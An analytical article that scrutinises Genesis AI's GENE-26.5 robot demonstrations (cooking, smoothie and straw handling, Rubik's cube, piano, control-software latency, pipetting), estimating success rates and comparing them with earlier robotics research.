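The last row is optimistic. Retrying the egg requires a spare egg and perhaps a clean bowl, and retrying anything near the hot pan takes time. The robot also has to notice the mistake, which is easy with a dropped whisk but hard with a sliver of shell in raw egg. Zhou's rates may already count steps that the robot fumbled and then completed as successes, in which case adding more tries would count those recoveries twice. Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) reports that Generalist, a rival, promotes its model's ability to improvise after a disruption. Genesis AI's launch documents don't describe how GENE-26.5 recovers from a mistake.

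The assumption of independence could be wrong in either direction. If a badly calibrated camera causes several failures in the same run, the failures are concentrated in fewer runs, and more runs succeed. At most, the whole recipe could work as often as its hardest step, 50% to 60% of the time. But if engineers measured each step from a tidy starting position, the rates would be too high for a real run, in which the robot might start cutting with egg on its fingers.

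Measuring how often the robot completes the whole recipe would be slow but feasible. Not counting the time to clean up and set out fresh ingredients, 500 runs would take more than 33 hours and 50 would take less than three and a half. Fifty runs would be enough to distinguish a robot that usually finishes the meal from one that rarely does.

### Real-time footage and working speed

The "1x speed" label on the cooking video means only that the footage plays in real time. Genesis AI says the robot works at roughly 60% to 70% of a person's speed overall, according to Particle.news' *Genesis AI Debuts GENE-26.5 and Human-Like Hand*. By that estimate, a person would finish the four-minute recipe in about two and a half minutes.

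That is still fast for a robot. Epoch AI found that robots typically take three to ten times as long as people, whereas 60% to 70% of human speed means taking about 1.4 to 1.7 times as long. The comparison depends on the person's skill, which the reports don't specify. A line cook would be much faster than someone following the recipe for the first time. In his June talk, Gervet said the meal took five minutes. He may have been rounding up or describing a slower run.

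A robot developer can hide a robot's slowness by speeding up the video. Tau Robotics's video of its humanoid cooking a burger runs at four times normal speed, according to Edwards (2026) in *Tau Robotics humanoid robot cooks its founder a burger*. If the robot appears to move as fast as a person in that video, it is moving at a quarter of a person's speed.

Working speed also doesn't account for failures. If a robot takes 10 seconds to crack an egg and succeeds on half its attempts, each success takes an average of 20 seconds and two eggs, plus any time spent cleaning up.

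### How many takes?

The Tau video has one advantage in that the company filmed the whole job in a single continuous take, according to Edwards. Genesis AI doesn't say how many takes it filmed or whether the four minutes are continuous.

If the chance of a faultless run is 4% to 14%, a film crew would need between seven and 27 takes on average to get one. Ten takes would give it a 32% to 79% chance. At ten minutes per take, including the reset, 27 takes would last four and a half hours. A crew could therefore get the video in an afternoon with a robot that fails most of the time. It might need fewer takes if it accepted one with a small recovery. The company has not given a take count. The closest it has come is a joke by Zhou, presumably about the whole project, that the team had "been cooking for a year", according to RoboHorizon's *Genesis AI's New Robot Brain Cooks, Plays Piano With One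 Model* (2026).

Longer footage would be more useful than the best take, though choosing the best take isn't dishonest and most robotics companies do it. Epoch AI gave weight to an hour-long uncut video of a parcel-sorting robot partly because viewers could see it struggle and recover. An hour of uncut cooking would show 15 attempts if resets took no time. At the rates above, about two at most would be faultless, but viewers could see how many of the others still produced edible food.

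### The smoothie and the straw

Making a smoothie is the company's other long kitchen task. The robot handles raw ingredients, pours, blends and serves the drink in mid-air with both hands. Genesis AI says the task requires careful handling of rigid objects, soft objects and liquids.

Pouring is difficult because the robot controls the liquid only indirectly. The flow depends on the jug's tilt, how much is left in it and how thick the drink is. A smoothie can cling to the rim and then slide out in a lump. The robot has to start tilting the jug back before the glass is full, because some of the liquid is still falling.

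When the robot serves in mid-air, no table holds the glass still, so any error in one arm's position adds to the error in the other's. The glass also gets heavier as it fills. A 300 ml drink adds about 3 N, which would make an arm as springy as the one in the tomato example sink by 6 mm unless its software compensated. That would cause a spill with a narrow tube, though probably not with a wide glass.

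In a separate clip, the robot handles a straw and its plastic cover, then flips the straw around in one hand. A plastic straw weighs around half a gram, less than a hundredth as much as an egg, so touch sensors can barely detect its weight. The straw and cover are also translucent, which makes their edges hard for a camera to find. Many depth cameras project infrared light, and they often fail on clear plastic because the light passes through it or reflects in the wrong direction.

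To flip the straw, some fingers must hold it while another pushes it round, then swap roles before it falls. A firm grip would make this safer but could flatten the straw, so the robot has to rely on timing. That arguably makes the few seconds of straw handling a better test of finger coordination than most of the four-minute omelette.

Zhou published success rates for cooking but not for making the smoothie or adding the straw. The clips of these two tasks are separate, so they don't show that the robot can do both in one run.

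### Doubts about the videos

Notebookcheck reports that many Reddit users admired the robot's fine motor skills in the videos, while others doubted that the scenes were authentic. According to RoboHorizon, Zhou described all the demonstrations as fully autonomous, which matches the company's captions.

Viewers have good reasons to be suspicious of robot videos. Tangermann, in *Google DeepMind Partner Posts Video of Fake Humanoid Robot*, describes a clip from a company called Qualia in which a humanoid figure turns off a light, and recalls that Tesla introduced its robot in 2021 with an actor in a bodysuit. Fortune (2025) reported that an Optimus robot handing out water at a Tesla event in December 2025 raised both hands towards its head and fell over backwards. The movement resembled that of a remote operator taking off a headset, and the incident added to doubts about the robot's autonomy.

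There is no comparable evidence against Genesis AI, and a company that had faked its footage would have little reason to tell a journalist that about half the eggs go wrong. Hidden teleoperation is harder to rule out from a video, but the robot's speed counts against it. In his June talk, Gervet said that teaching a robot to make a salad by teleoperation would take half an hour. If that is roughly right, steering one through an omelette in four minutes would be very difficult. But he was arguing against teleoperation, and a practised operator with good equipment could be much faster. On balance, the runs were probably autonomous.

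An "autonomous" task can still involve some human help. Someone presumably laid out the ingredients, perhaps in the same places as in the training recordings. Genesis AI also describes the smoothie task as "language-instructed" without saying who or what gives the instructions. Given a single request for a smoothie, the robot would have to work out the order of the steps itself. If a person typed a new instruction after each step, that person would be doing the planning and perhaps deciding when a step had succeeded, though the robot would still control its own hands. A live run would answer most of these questions, particularly if visitors brought their own eggs and chose where to put them.

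## Solving a Rubik's cube

A separate program, which Genesis AI calls an external solver, works out the moves for the Rubik's cube. The system puts each move into a language instruction, and GENE-26.5 carries it out with two hands while holding the cube in the air. In its press release, Genesis AI says the task requires "high-speed reasoning", but the reasoning about the puzzle happens in the solver. Genesis AI doesn't say who or what instructs the robot when it makes the smoothie.

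This is a sensible way to divide the work, because the puzzle itself is easy for a computer. A cube has about 43 quintillion possible arrangements, but mathematicians have proved that 20 moves are always enough to solve it, counting a half turn as one move. Many robot builders use Herbert Kociemba's two-phase algorithm, which first looks for moves that bring the cube to a state it can solve without quarter turns of the four side faces, and then solves it from there. Genesis AI doesn't name its solver.

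### From the solver to the fingers

Cube solvers write moves with six letters: U, D, L, R, F and B, for the up, down, left, right, front and back faces. A letter alone means a quarter turn clockwise, as seen by someone looking straight at that face. An apostrophe means anticlockwise, and a 2 means a half turn. OpenAI tested an earlier cube-solving robot with a scramble that ends in F D' L2, according to Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*. One way to solve that cube is to undo the scramble from the end, starting with L2 D F'. Genesis AI hasn't published the wording of its instructions, but for these three moves they might look like this:

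| Move from the solver | Possible instruction | What the model has to manage |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | "Turn the left face halfway round" | Hold the other two layers still, turn the left one, and probably let go and grip it again partway |
| D | "Turn the bottom face a quarter clockwise" | Reach the underside without dropping the cube, or tip the cube first |
| F' | "Turn the front face a quarter anticlockwise" | Move a hand to the front and keep the other hand's fingers out of the way |

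The first column is pure calculation and would be the same for any robot. The third column is what the model has to learn: where to put each finger, how hard to squeeze and when to stop.

The solver's moves have to be relabeled whenever the robot reorients the cube. If the robot tips the cube to bring the bottom face to the front, the old front face moves to the top. The solver's D then becomes F, and the F' after it becomes U'. Ordinary software can do this relabeling as long as it has the cube's current orientation.

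Genesis AI says the solver produces "closed-loop action commands on the fly", which presumably means it checks the cube as the robot works. If the robot turned the bottom face the wrong way, the solver could correct the mistake with D2, a half turn of that face, which would add one move instead of ruining the solve. To do this, the system has to read the cube's colours, and a camera sees at most three faces at a time. The company doesn't say how its system reads the other faces, or whether the cube had sensors or markers.

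### Why a small error jams the cube

A standard cube is 57 mm wide, and each small piece is 19 mm wide. To turn one outer layer, the robot has to hold the other two still. *Benchmarking Robot Manipulation with the Rubik's Cube* (Yang, Lancaster and colleagues, 2022) describes the two ways this goes wrong. The middle layer can turn by accident if the holding hand touches only the far layer, and nothing can turn if the hand touches all three. An error of half a piece, or about 9.5 mm, is enough to cause either problem. The corners of a turning layer also swing out nearly 12 mm beyond the cube's flat sides and will hit any finger resting there.

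The turn then has to stop close to 90°. If the top layer stops 5° short, its seams are misaligned with the seams below by $28.5 \times \sin 5^\circ \approx 2.5$ mm at the edge of the cube. Part of the top layer is left in the path of the right face and blocks its next turn.

Real cubes are slightly elastic, and a face that is only a little out of line often snaps into place. Akkaya and colleagues note that the amount of misalignment a cube tolerates varies greatly between models. Their first simulated cube had perfectly sharp edges and jammed so easily that they had to bevel each piece by about 1.4 mm. Genesis AI doesn't say which cube it used, and one that tolerates more misalignment would make the task considerably easier.

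The company also says that using two hands makes the challenge "even more demanding", which is debatable. Two hands and two arms have more joints to coordinate, but one hand can hold the cube while the other turns it. A single hand has to do both with the same five fingers, which is why people also find one-handed solving harder.

### OpenAI's one-handed robot

OpenAI worked on solving the cube one-handed in 2019, using a human-like hand made by the Shadow Robot Company. It trained the policy entirely in simulation by reinforcement learning and used Kociemba's algorithm to choose the moves. The hand turned only the top face. To turn any other face, it first rolled the cube to bring that face to the top.

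OpenAI used a method it called automatic domain randomisation, which varied the simulated world to keep the policy from relying on one simulator's errors. Training began with one set of conditions. The software widened the range of conditions when the policy did well enough at the edge of the current range, and narrowed it when the policy did badly. By the end, gravity varied from 6 to 14 m/s², the cube's width from 49 to 66 mm and its mass from 36 to 158 grams. A policy that can handle all these variations has a fair chance of handling the real robot too. The training took several months and added up to about 13,000 years of simulated practice.

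The policy also had a memory, which let it adapt during a run. In simulation, each roll of the cube took about 1.6 seconds less once the policy had adapted to the conditions. On the real robot, the policy kept working, though less well, when the researchers tied some of the hand's fingers together or prodded the cube with a plush giraffe.

The sensing was much less like a person's. The hand sat in a cage with three cameras, and a motion-capture system tracked lights in the fingertips. For most tests, the researchers used a cube with built-in sensors that measured the angle of each face with an average error of about 6°. For the others, they used cameras and a nearly ordinary cube, with a corner cut off each centre sticker so that the software could tell how far a face had turned. Their best vision model misjudged the top face's angle by about 14° on average.

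They ran ten trials of each version with the same scramble. It consisted of 26 quarter turns and needed 17 rolls of the cube, or 43 steps in all. The hand started with a solved cube and scrambled it, which is as hard physically as solving it. A trial ended if the hand dropped the cube or spent more than 128 seconds on one step. These are the results for the best policy:

| How the robot measured the faces | Completed half the scramble (22 steps) | Completed the full scramble (43 steps) |
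|---|---|---|
| Sensors inside the cube | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Cameras only | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

OpenAI wrote in its public summary, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), that the robot solved the cube 60% of the time, and 20% of the time for a "maximally difficult" scramble. Both figures come from the cube with sensors inside, and the 60% applies to scrambles that take about 15 quarter turns to undo. "Maximally difficult" slightly overstates the difficulty, because the scramble was a random one written with 26 quarter turns, and almost every cube can be solved in fewer. The 20% figure is based on two successes in ten trials, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 51%.

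Even a 20% success rate required the hand to complete each step about 96% of the time, assuming the steps failed independently ($0.963^{43} \approx 0.20$). The paper gives the full table, including the zero, and OpenAI released uncut footage.

### Later cube-solving robots

Seven years later, one-handed robots had become far more reliable, at least with a simpler cube. In *FINGR*, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2026) used a 22-joint hand from Sharpa to solve cubes with two pieces along each edge instead of three. The thumb and middle finger held the cube while the other three fingers turned it. The team trained the policy on 435 successful turns, about half an hour of data, demonstrated by an operator wearing a motion-capture glove.

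The policy completed 297 of 300 test turns. A standard flow-matching policy trained on the same turns completed about 80%. Most of the gain came from describing the cube's position relative to each fingertip, and the rest from training the network to predict how contact forces, the turning layer and the fingers would change next.

The complete system solved all ten scrambled cubes, taking 137 seconds on average. Four of the 185 planned turns failed, but the system checked the cube again and planned new moves. This is good evidence that checking the cube during a solve helps, as Genesis AI seems to do. The test was easier than OpenAI's in some ways, because the cube carried coded markers for the cameras and, in nine of the ten solves, the robot put the cube down on a table to change its grip.

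A robot can solve a Rubik's cube without hands. In *Solving a Giant Rubik's Cube with a Quadruped Robot* (Amiet, Sánchez-Blanco Repgen and colleagues, 2026), a four-legged robot solved a 40 cm cube with its front feet. One foot pinned the bottom layer while the other pushed the layers above it. The robot walked around the cube to read the colours, and completed three solves of about 30 steps in eight to nine minutes each.

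Machines built only to solve the cube are much faster. Qué!'s *Un robot resuelve el cubo Rubik en 0,081 segundos* (2026) reports that Mitsubishi Electric took back the record in December 2026 with a time of 0.081 seconds, and that the strength of the cube now limits the speed.

### Was it the first two-handed solve?

Genesis AI writes that, to its knowledge, GENE-26.5 is the first "general-purpose bimanual robotic system" to solve a Rubik's cube. The only earlier robot the company names is OpenAI's, but two-armed robots had been solving cubes for decades.

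The oldest report, SCHMIDTG's *Rubik's Robot* (1995), is a mailing-list message describing a two-armed Kawasaki robot at a Detroit trade show that read a scrambled cube with a video camera and solved it using only its grippers, without resting it on anything. SCHMIDTG had missed the show and was passing on someone else's account.

A cube-solving robot at the University of Washington is much better documented. *Prospects for Combining Task and Motion Planning*, by Yang, Lancaster and Smith, describes how a PR2, a two-armed research robot, solved a cube from any starting state. One gripper held two layers while the other turned the third by twisting its wrist. The team changed the robot only by adding sensors to the grippers that detected the cube just before contact. Without these sensors, the robot typically made a fatal error after about eight moves, because each regrasp added to the uncertainty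 about the cube's position.

In the laboratory's later benchmark paper, submitted in 2019, Yang and colleagues reported that the PR2, using the sensors, made 100 correct rotations in a row in about 37 minutes. It also completed five consecutive sequences of 20 rotations, each long enough to solve any cube, in about seven minutes per sequence. This is very slow, but Genesis AI has not published a reliability result of this kind.

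Several commercial robots had done it too:

- Baxter, a factory robot made by Brooks's former company Rethink Robotics, solved a cube with its standard cameras and arms, according to Gizmodo. Katabarwa (2019), in *Baxter Solves the Rubik's Cube*, says that Rethink's demonstration used an external scanner to read the colours. Katabarwa's own attempt with a Baxter needed a holder for the cube and human help, because the two arms' errors built up.
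- A dual-arm Yaskawa industrial robot solved one for a Guinness World Records museum, as shown in Electronics360's *Dual arm Yaskawa robot solves a 3x3 Rubik's Cube* (2020).
- YuMi, a two-armed robot designed to work alongside people, is the basis of a cube-solving cell in *Aplicación de un robot colaborativo de dos brazos* (2021), a Spanish conference paper.

Genesis AI's claim depends on what "general-purpose" means. If it refers to the hardware, the claim is wrong, because the PR2 and Baxter were general-purpose robots by any ordinary definition, and the PR2 had no special fingers or fixtures for the cube.

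If it refers to the software, Genesis AI has a better case. The PR2 followed a hand-written program that specified the arm movements for each turn and could do nothing else. GENE-26.5 learned its movements and used the same weights to cook and handle a pipette. No earlier two-armed robot is known to have done anything similar, so this may well be the first two-handed solve by a learned model that also does unrelated jobs. However, the solver is specific to the cube, and the model probably needed separate recordings of cube turns, as it did for most of the hard skills.

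Genesis AI has published no success rate, number of moves or solving time for the cube, though viewers can time the solve in the video. It also doesn't say how thoroughly the cube was scrambled, and OpenAI's results show how much that matters. The Washington benchmark needs only a standard cube, a table and free software, and the PR2 completed five sequences of 20 rotations in only about 35 minutes.

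## Playing the piano and the control software

Genesis AI trained a piano policy separate from GENE-26.5, using reinforcement learning in simulation guided by human demonstrations. It did this to test its control software "and for fun". The introduction to the company's blog post lists the piano among the tasks that the robot performs with "the same model", but the company corrects this further down. In its press release, Genesis AI credits GENE-26.5 with playing "at a human level".

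The company's usual fine-tuning on robot recordings would probably have failed here. Xie, Qi and Sadigh (2026) note in *HandelBot* that teleoperation, the standard way to make such recordings, often doesn't work for the piano because an operator can't move a robot's fingers quickly and independently enough. In a simulator, the robot can instead find the movements by trial and error.

### Practising in a simulator

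Genesis AI says only that it followed a piano environment "built from prior work". The best-known one comes from Zakka, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RoboPianist*, who put two simulated human-like hands at a keyboard with all 88 keys. Twenty times a second, the policy receives the positions of the hands and keys and a list of the notes due next. It outputs a target for every joint, plus one for the sustain pedal. The software then scores the result:

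- It gives points for each correct key, and more points the further down the key goes.
- It subtracts a fixed penalty if any wrong key sounds.
- It gives points for keeping each finger close to the key it has to play.
- It subtracts points for wasted energy.

The penalty has to be the same however many wrong keys sound, because when it varied with the number, the policy learned to hover over the keyboard and play nothing. The points for finger position rely on labels that assign a finger to each note. When the researchers removed them, the policy's score stayed at zero, presumably because random finger movements almost never hit the right key at the right moment, so it had nothing to learn from.

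Human demonstrations can provide a similar hint. *PianoMime* (Qian, Urain and colleagues, 2024) trained policies for individual songs from YouTube videos of pianists. *Expressive Robotic Pianist* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also used videos, and rewarded the policy for keeping the robot's hand in a similar shape to the pianist's. Without this reward, the robot moved its wrist when it should have tucked its thumb under, and missed notes. Genesis AI doesn't say whether its demonstrations came from videos or from its glove, or how it used them in training.

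Zakka and colleagues trained a new policy for each song. A policy trained on 16 songs at once scored almost nothing on *Für Elise*, whereas one trained only on that piece scored about 0.7 out of 1. Chen, Zhao and colleagues later trained a single flow-matching network to play nearly 1,000 pieces in simulation (*Dexterous Robotic Piano Playing at Scale*, 2025), but it averaged only 0.55 on 100 pieces that were new to it. Training a policy for particular pieces is therefore normal in this field and no reason to criticise Genesis AI, but the separate policy's playing isn't evidence about GENE-26.5.

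### *Ferris Wheel*, *Rush E* and the one-hour claim

*Rush E* is popular online and known for passages too dense for any human to play. Its opening is far easier, and Genesis AI doesn't say which part its clip covers.

The reported tempo is about 130 beats a minute. Notebookcheck writes 130 keystrokes a minute, which must be a mistake, since two notes a second would be a beginner's pace. At 130 beats a minute, a beat lasts 462 ms and a quarter-beat note about 115 ms, so a run of such notes requires nearly nine keystrokes a second.

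Outlook Business reports that Zhou told Business Insider his team had trained a robot to play a new song within an hour, using combined human and robot data. He could have meant an hour of recordings, an hour of computing or an hour at a real piano. An hour of computing is plausible. Zakka and colleagues used five million steps per song, or about 69 hours of playing, but a thousand simulated pianos running in parallel at normal speed would finish that in just over four minutes, not counting the time to update the network.

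The robot data is harder to explain, because the blog post mentions only simulation and human demonstrations. The robot may also have practised on the real piano, which Xie and colleagues found necessary in their own work. Their simulation-trained policies scored between 5 and 29 out of 100 on five well-known songs when run on two real robot hands with live readings from the joints. The fingers overshot their keys, or pressed so hard that they got stuck. The team then corrected the fingers' sideways aim and let the robot practise each song for another 30 to 60 minutes, which raised the score for *Twinkle Twinkle* to 81.

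The system in *GAP* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) needed less practice. Its network learned in simulation how small corrections change the result, then applied this to a real right hand. The score for an excerpt from Beethoven's Fifth Symphony rose from 0.75 to 0.87 out of 1 in about 50 minutes. An hour per piece is therefore believable under any of the three readings, though Zhou's claim would be most impressive if the hour covered everything from the first recording to the finished performance.

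### Nobody has published a note count

The scores in these studies are F1 scores, which combine two fractions. Precision is the share of the pressed keys that were correct, and recall is the share of the correct keys that the robot pressed. If a piece has 100 notes and the robot plays 90 of them plus 30 wrong ones, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.90 and its F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.90}{0.75 + 0.90} \approx 0.82$$

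(Some researchers count notes, as here, while others compare the keys at every moment, so scores from different papers are only roughly comparable.)

Genesis AI has published no F1 score or other measure of note accuracy. Note accuracy would be one of the easiest things in the announcement to measure, because a digital piano can record every keystroke. Liang and colleagues measured it this way over ten trials per piece and got average scores from 0.80 to 0.95 with one robot hand.

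Accurate notes would still not make the playing human-level. In the same study, human pianists scored lower than the robot, mainly because they don't keep a perfectly constant tempo, so the researchers also asked 125 people to rank four recordings of *Für Elise*, two by humans and two by robots. Untrained listeners had no significant preference between the better robot and the humans, but trained pianists clearly preferred the humans. Loudness was part of the difference, and Zakka and colleagues' reward ignores it. Genesis AI doesn't say whether its own reward included loudness, and it has published no listening test.

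The music in Genesis AI's videos is probably harder than most of what these laboratories attempted. Xie and colleagues, who describe their system as the first learned one to play a real piano with two hands, used only three fingers per hand and played only simple songs. Playing a fast two-handed piece is an achievement if most of the notes are right, and anyone who knows the music can roughly judge by ear whether they are.

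### From a joint target to a motor current

Genesis AI calls the piano a "Control Stack Stress Test". The control stack is the software between the policy and the motors. For a single reach to a key, it works roughly like this:

1. The policy outputs a target angle for each joint. Genesis AI doesn't say how often, but 20 times a second would be typical.
2. The control software works out intermediate targets, so that a joint speeds up and slows down smoothly. It runs at 500 Hz, or once every 2 ms, which would give it 25 cycles for each output of a 20 Hz policy.
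3. An impedance controller compares each joint's target with its actual position and calculates a torque to bring them together.
4. Low-level controllers turn this torque into currents. A PID controller corrects an error according to its size, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. Field-oriented control then times the currents in the motor's windings so that their magnetic field always pulls at the most effective angle.

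The impedance controller makes the joint behave as if a spring and a damper connected it to its target:

$$\tau = K(q_d - q) + D(\dot q_d - \dot q)$$

Here $\tau$ is the torque, $q$ and $q_d$ are the actual and target angles, the dots mark their speeds, and $K$ and $D$ set the stiffness and damping. A soft spring lets the arm give way when it bumps into the piano, but it also lets the arm lag behind its target. If the software sends no target speed, the damper resists every movement, and a joint moving at a steady speed trails its target by a time of $D/K$. With $K = 100$ N·m/rad and $D = 8$ N·m·s/rad, the lag is 80 ms, even with no computing or communication delay.

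Genesis AI's controller accepts target speeds as well as positions, which removes this drag when the joint moves at the intended speed. *ExtremControl* (2026) tested the idea on a humanoid that copied a person's movements. The delay fell roughly in proportion to how much of the target speed the controller used, but the tracking error rose.

The software also has to finish every 2 ms cycle on time. An ordinary operating system may leave a program waiting while it runs other tasks, and a 10 ms wait would make the arm miss five updates. Genesis AI uses PREEMPT_RT, a version of the Linux kernel that Intel's *Real-time Determinism* recommends for control with predictable timing. It also reserves some processor cores for the control programs. Both arms share one EtherCAT network, a fast industrial form of Ethernet with synchronised clocks, so they can start a movement together.

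### Ten times closer to the target

Genesis AI compared its software with the arm supplier's controller. In one test, an arm followed a circle 15 cm across in four seconds. In another, a single joint swung back and forth while the company measured its latency, the delay between command and response. The last two rows of the table are calculated from those delays.

| | Supplier's controller | Genesis AI's controller | Genesis AI's, specially tuned |
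|---|---|---|---|
| Average error on the circle | about 20 mm | about 2 mm | Not published |
| Delay of a single joint | about 80 ms | 9 ms | about 3 ms |
| Distance behind on the circle from that delay | 9.4 mm | 1.1 mm | 0.4 mm |
| Delay as a share of a 115 ms note | 69% | 8% | 3% |

The circle has a circumference of 47.1 cm, so the arm moves at about 11.8 cm a second, and an 80 ms delay leaves it 9.4 mm behind. This is less than half of the supplier's 20 mm error. Friction or weight stretching the controller's imaginary spring could explain the rest. With the stiffness above, an uncorrected load of 2 N·m turns a joint by 0.02 radians, which moves a hand 60 cm away by 12 mm.

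If every joint had the same 80 ms delay, which is 69% of a note, the whole piece would just start 80 ms late. A delay is a problem when the arm lags and the fingers don't. If the arm is moving sideways at 30 cm a second and its fingers strike on time, an 80 ms lag puts them 24 mm from where they should be, slightly more than the width of a white key. A 9 ms lag puts them 2.7 mm off, which is usually close enough.

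The improvement is large, but the tests cover only the arms, and piano playing depends mostly on the fingers. The circular motion is also much slower than piano playing can require. Moving a hand an octave, about 16 cm, within a single 115 ms note takes an average speed of 1.4 m/s, nearly 12 times as fast as the circle. Genesis AI compared its software with the supplier's controller at default settings, so careful tuning of that controller might have reduced the difference.

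The company calls the 3 ms figure "end-to-end", but it covers only the path from a command to the joint's movement. *GAE* (2026), a study of humanoid teleoperation, also counts sensing, communication, preprocessing and the policy's computing time as sources of delay. If a robot's cameras and neural network together take 100 ms, the new controller cuts its total reaction time from 180 ms to 109 ms, which is useful but far less than a ninefold gain. The controller helps most with movements that the policy plans ahead, such as those for a piece of music it has already learned.

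### Why delay matters more when people provide the data

Teleoperated robots lag behind their operators. *Towards Miniature Humanoid Tele-Loco-Manipulation Using Virtual Reality and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a lag of 220 ms between an operator's hand and the robot's. Operators soon learn to allow for this, for instance by waiting for the arm to arrive before closing the fingers. The recording contains both the early command and the late movement, so a model trained on it learns commands that suit that particular robot.

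A glove or camera records a human hand, which has none of the robot's delays. Suppose a technician reaches for a 1 cm cap at 20 cm a second and starts to close their fingers just as they reach it. If a robot copying the movement has fingers that respond in 9 ms but an arm that responds in 80 ms, its fingers start to close 71 ms too early, when the hand is still 14 mm short, and may miss the cap. If the arm also responds in 9 ms, the arm and fingers stay synchronized and the recorded timing works.

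This makes the control software much more important to Genesis AI than to a company that relies on teleoperation. It also makes the piano a sensible test, because the policy learned in a simulator and not from recordings of the real arms. It has the same problem if those arms respond differently from the simulated ones.

Other researchers train their policies to handle delay. *GAE*'s policy receives the length of the delay and out-of-date information about the operator's movement, and is rewarded for matching where the operator is now, so it learns to anticipate. Chen, Li and colleagues varied the simulated delay from 2.5 to 30 ms for the hand and from 5 to 50 ms for the arm. Genesis AI objects that real delays are hard to model because they change with the arm's position, speed, load and contacts. That is a good reason to make them small, and an arm with an 80 ms delay would have been well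 above Chen, Li and colleagues' range. But a policy can learn to cope with delays that nobody has modelled exactly, as OpenAI's cube-solving hand did with friction and weight. Fast control makes learning from people easier but isn't strictly necessary for it, and Genesis AI has not reported how much worse GENE-26.5 performs with the supplier's controller.

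## Laboratory pipetting and wire harnessing

Pipetting and wire harnessing are the two demonstrations closest to existing paid jobs. Johnivan (2026), in *Genesis AI Unveils ‘Robot Brain’ to Give Humanoids a Human Touch*, asked whether better hands can take robots beyond eye-catching demos to useful work in places such as laboratories and factories. For these tasks, that depends mostly on how often the robot makes mistakes and whether anyone notices them. A tube with slightly too little liquid is much harder to spot than a dropped egg.

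### From the beaker to the centrifuge

A pipette is a hand-held instrument that draws a set volume of liquid into a disposable plastic tip. In the video, the robot picks up a pipette, pushes the end into a tip, moves liquid from a beaker to a tube, ejects the tip and screws a cap onto the tube. It opens a centrifuge, which separates the contents of tubes by spinning them, and places the tube in the rotor. It also shifts the pipette within its hand to hang it back on the rack. Genesis AI calls this "high-precision lab experiments" in its press release. The steps are real laboratory work, but the phrase overstates the preparation of one sample.

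Genesis AI says the task requires "millimeter-level precision", but some steps need finer precision. The company gives few dimensions, so the examples below assume plausible ones.

The robot's first grasp of the pipette affects the steps that follow. If the robot holds the pipette 15 cm above its lower end, a tilt of 1° moves that end by 2.6 mm. The end is 5 mm wide and the opening in the tip is 7 mm, so the robot can miss the centre by only 1 mm before the two rims collide. Both parts are tapered, which helps guide them together, and the policy can correct its aim from the camera images. This correction is needed because the arms' average error in the circle test was about 2 mm.

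Drawing up the liquid is harder to judge from a video. On a manual pipette, the user presses the plunger to a first stop, puts the tip a few millimetres into the liquid, and slowly lets the plunger rise. Pressing past the first stop empties the last drops from the tip when dispensing, but doing so before drawing up liquid takes in too much. If the plunger of a 1,000-microlitre (µl) pipette travels 12.5 mm to the first stop, pressing 1 mm too far draws up an extra 80 µl, an error of 8%. People feel the stop as a sudden increase in resistance, but the robot may have to detect it from joint positions and motor currents alone.

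The fingers must turn the 1 cm cap, let go, move back and grip it again. A quarter turn moves the fingertips about 8 mm round the rim. The cap also has to start level. If the ridges of the thread are 2 mm apart, a tilt of about 6° raises one side by half the spacing, and the cap may catch on the wrong ridge. It can then feel tight but still leak in the centrifuge.

To open the centrifuge, the robot nudges a small button. Putting the tube in the rotor takes reasonable aim, but a technician also has to balance the rotor with a tube of equal weight on the opposite side. The outward force of an unbalanced mass $m$ at radius $r$ is

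$$F = m\,\omega^2 r$$

where $\omega$ is the speed of rotation. At 13,000 turns a minute and a radius of 8 cm, a difference of a single gram pulls the rotor sideways with about 148 N, the weight of 15 kg. Many centrifuges detect this and stop. Genesis AI's description doesn't mention a balancing tube, closing the lid or starting the machine, so a person may still have had some of the job to do.

### What a laboratory would need to know

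Genesis AI has not published the intended volume or the volume that ended up in the tube, which is the most basic measure of the result. For a 1,000 µl pipette, the international standard for piston pipettes, ISO 8655, limits the average error to 8 µl and the random variation between doses to 3 µl. With the plunger described above, 8 µl corresponds to a tenth of a millimetre of thumb movement. The standard covers only the instrument, and the user adds further error by pressing too far, releasing too fast or tilting the tip.

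This would be easy to test. A microlitre of water weighs almost exactly a milligram, so technicians calibrate pipettes by weighing repeated doses. Genesis AI could put the tube on a balance and have the robot fill it a hundred times. An electronic pipette, in which a motor moves the piston and the thumb only presses a button, would avoid much of the problem and make the robot more useful, though the demonstration would be less impressive.

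Contamination is harder to see than a wrong volume. The robot might brush a clean tip against its own fingers, or carry a droplet from one tube to the next. Some laboratory methods magnify such mistakes. The polymerase chain reaction, which copies DNA, can double the amount in each cycle, so one stray molecule can become about a billion after 30 cycles. A common check is to alternate samples with tubes of pure water, then test the water for contamination. The video shows one transfer into one tube, so there is no other sample for the liquid to contaminate.

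Laboratory staff would also want to know the error rate over a whole shift. If each of eight steps worked 90% to 95% of the time, like most steps of the cooking task, the robot would finish only 43% to 66% of its runs. At 99% per step, it would finish about 92%, or about 12 failures in an eight-hour shift of 160 tubes at three minutes each. A technician could cope with that if the robot stopped and asked for help each time, but if it carried on with the wrong volume, a single failure could waste a week of work on the sample.

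Proving a very low error rate takes a long time. To be 95% confident that the robot fails less than once in 1,000 tubes, engineers would need to watch it handle about 3,000 in a row without a failure. At three minutes each, this would take 150 hours. Simulated tests would be faster, but the simulator would have to model liquid in a narrow plastic tip accurately enough to predict errors of a few microlitres.

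### When a machine without hands is better

Laboratories have used robots to move liquids for decades. A typical liquid-handling machine carries one or more pipettes on a frame above a flat deck. It can be programmed with the position of every well because the plates have standard dimensions and sit in fixed slots. On the common 96-well plate, the centres of neighbouring wells are 9 mm apart. Motors move the pistons directly, which avoids the human error of pressing a pipette's plunger too far. Many machines can also sense the surface of the liquid.

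They are also much faster at repetitive work. At 20 seconds per well, a robot with a hand-held pipette would need 32 minutes to fill a 96-well plate, while a machine with 96 pipettes fills all the wells at once. No improvement to GENE-26.5 would make a five-fingered hand competitive at this. A basic benchtop machine can also cost less than a $32,000 pair of Wuji hands.

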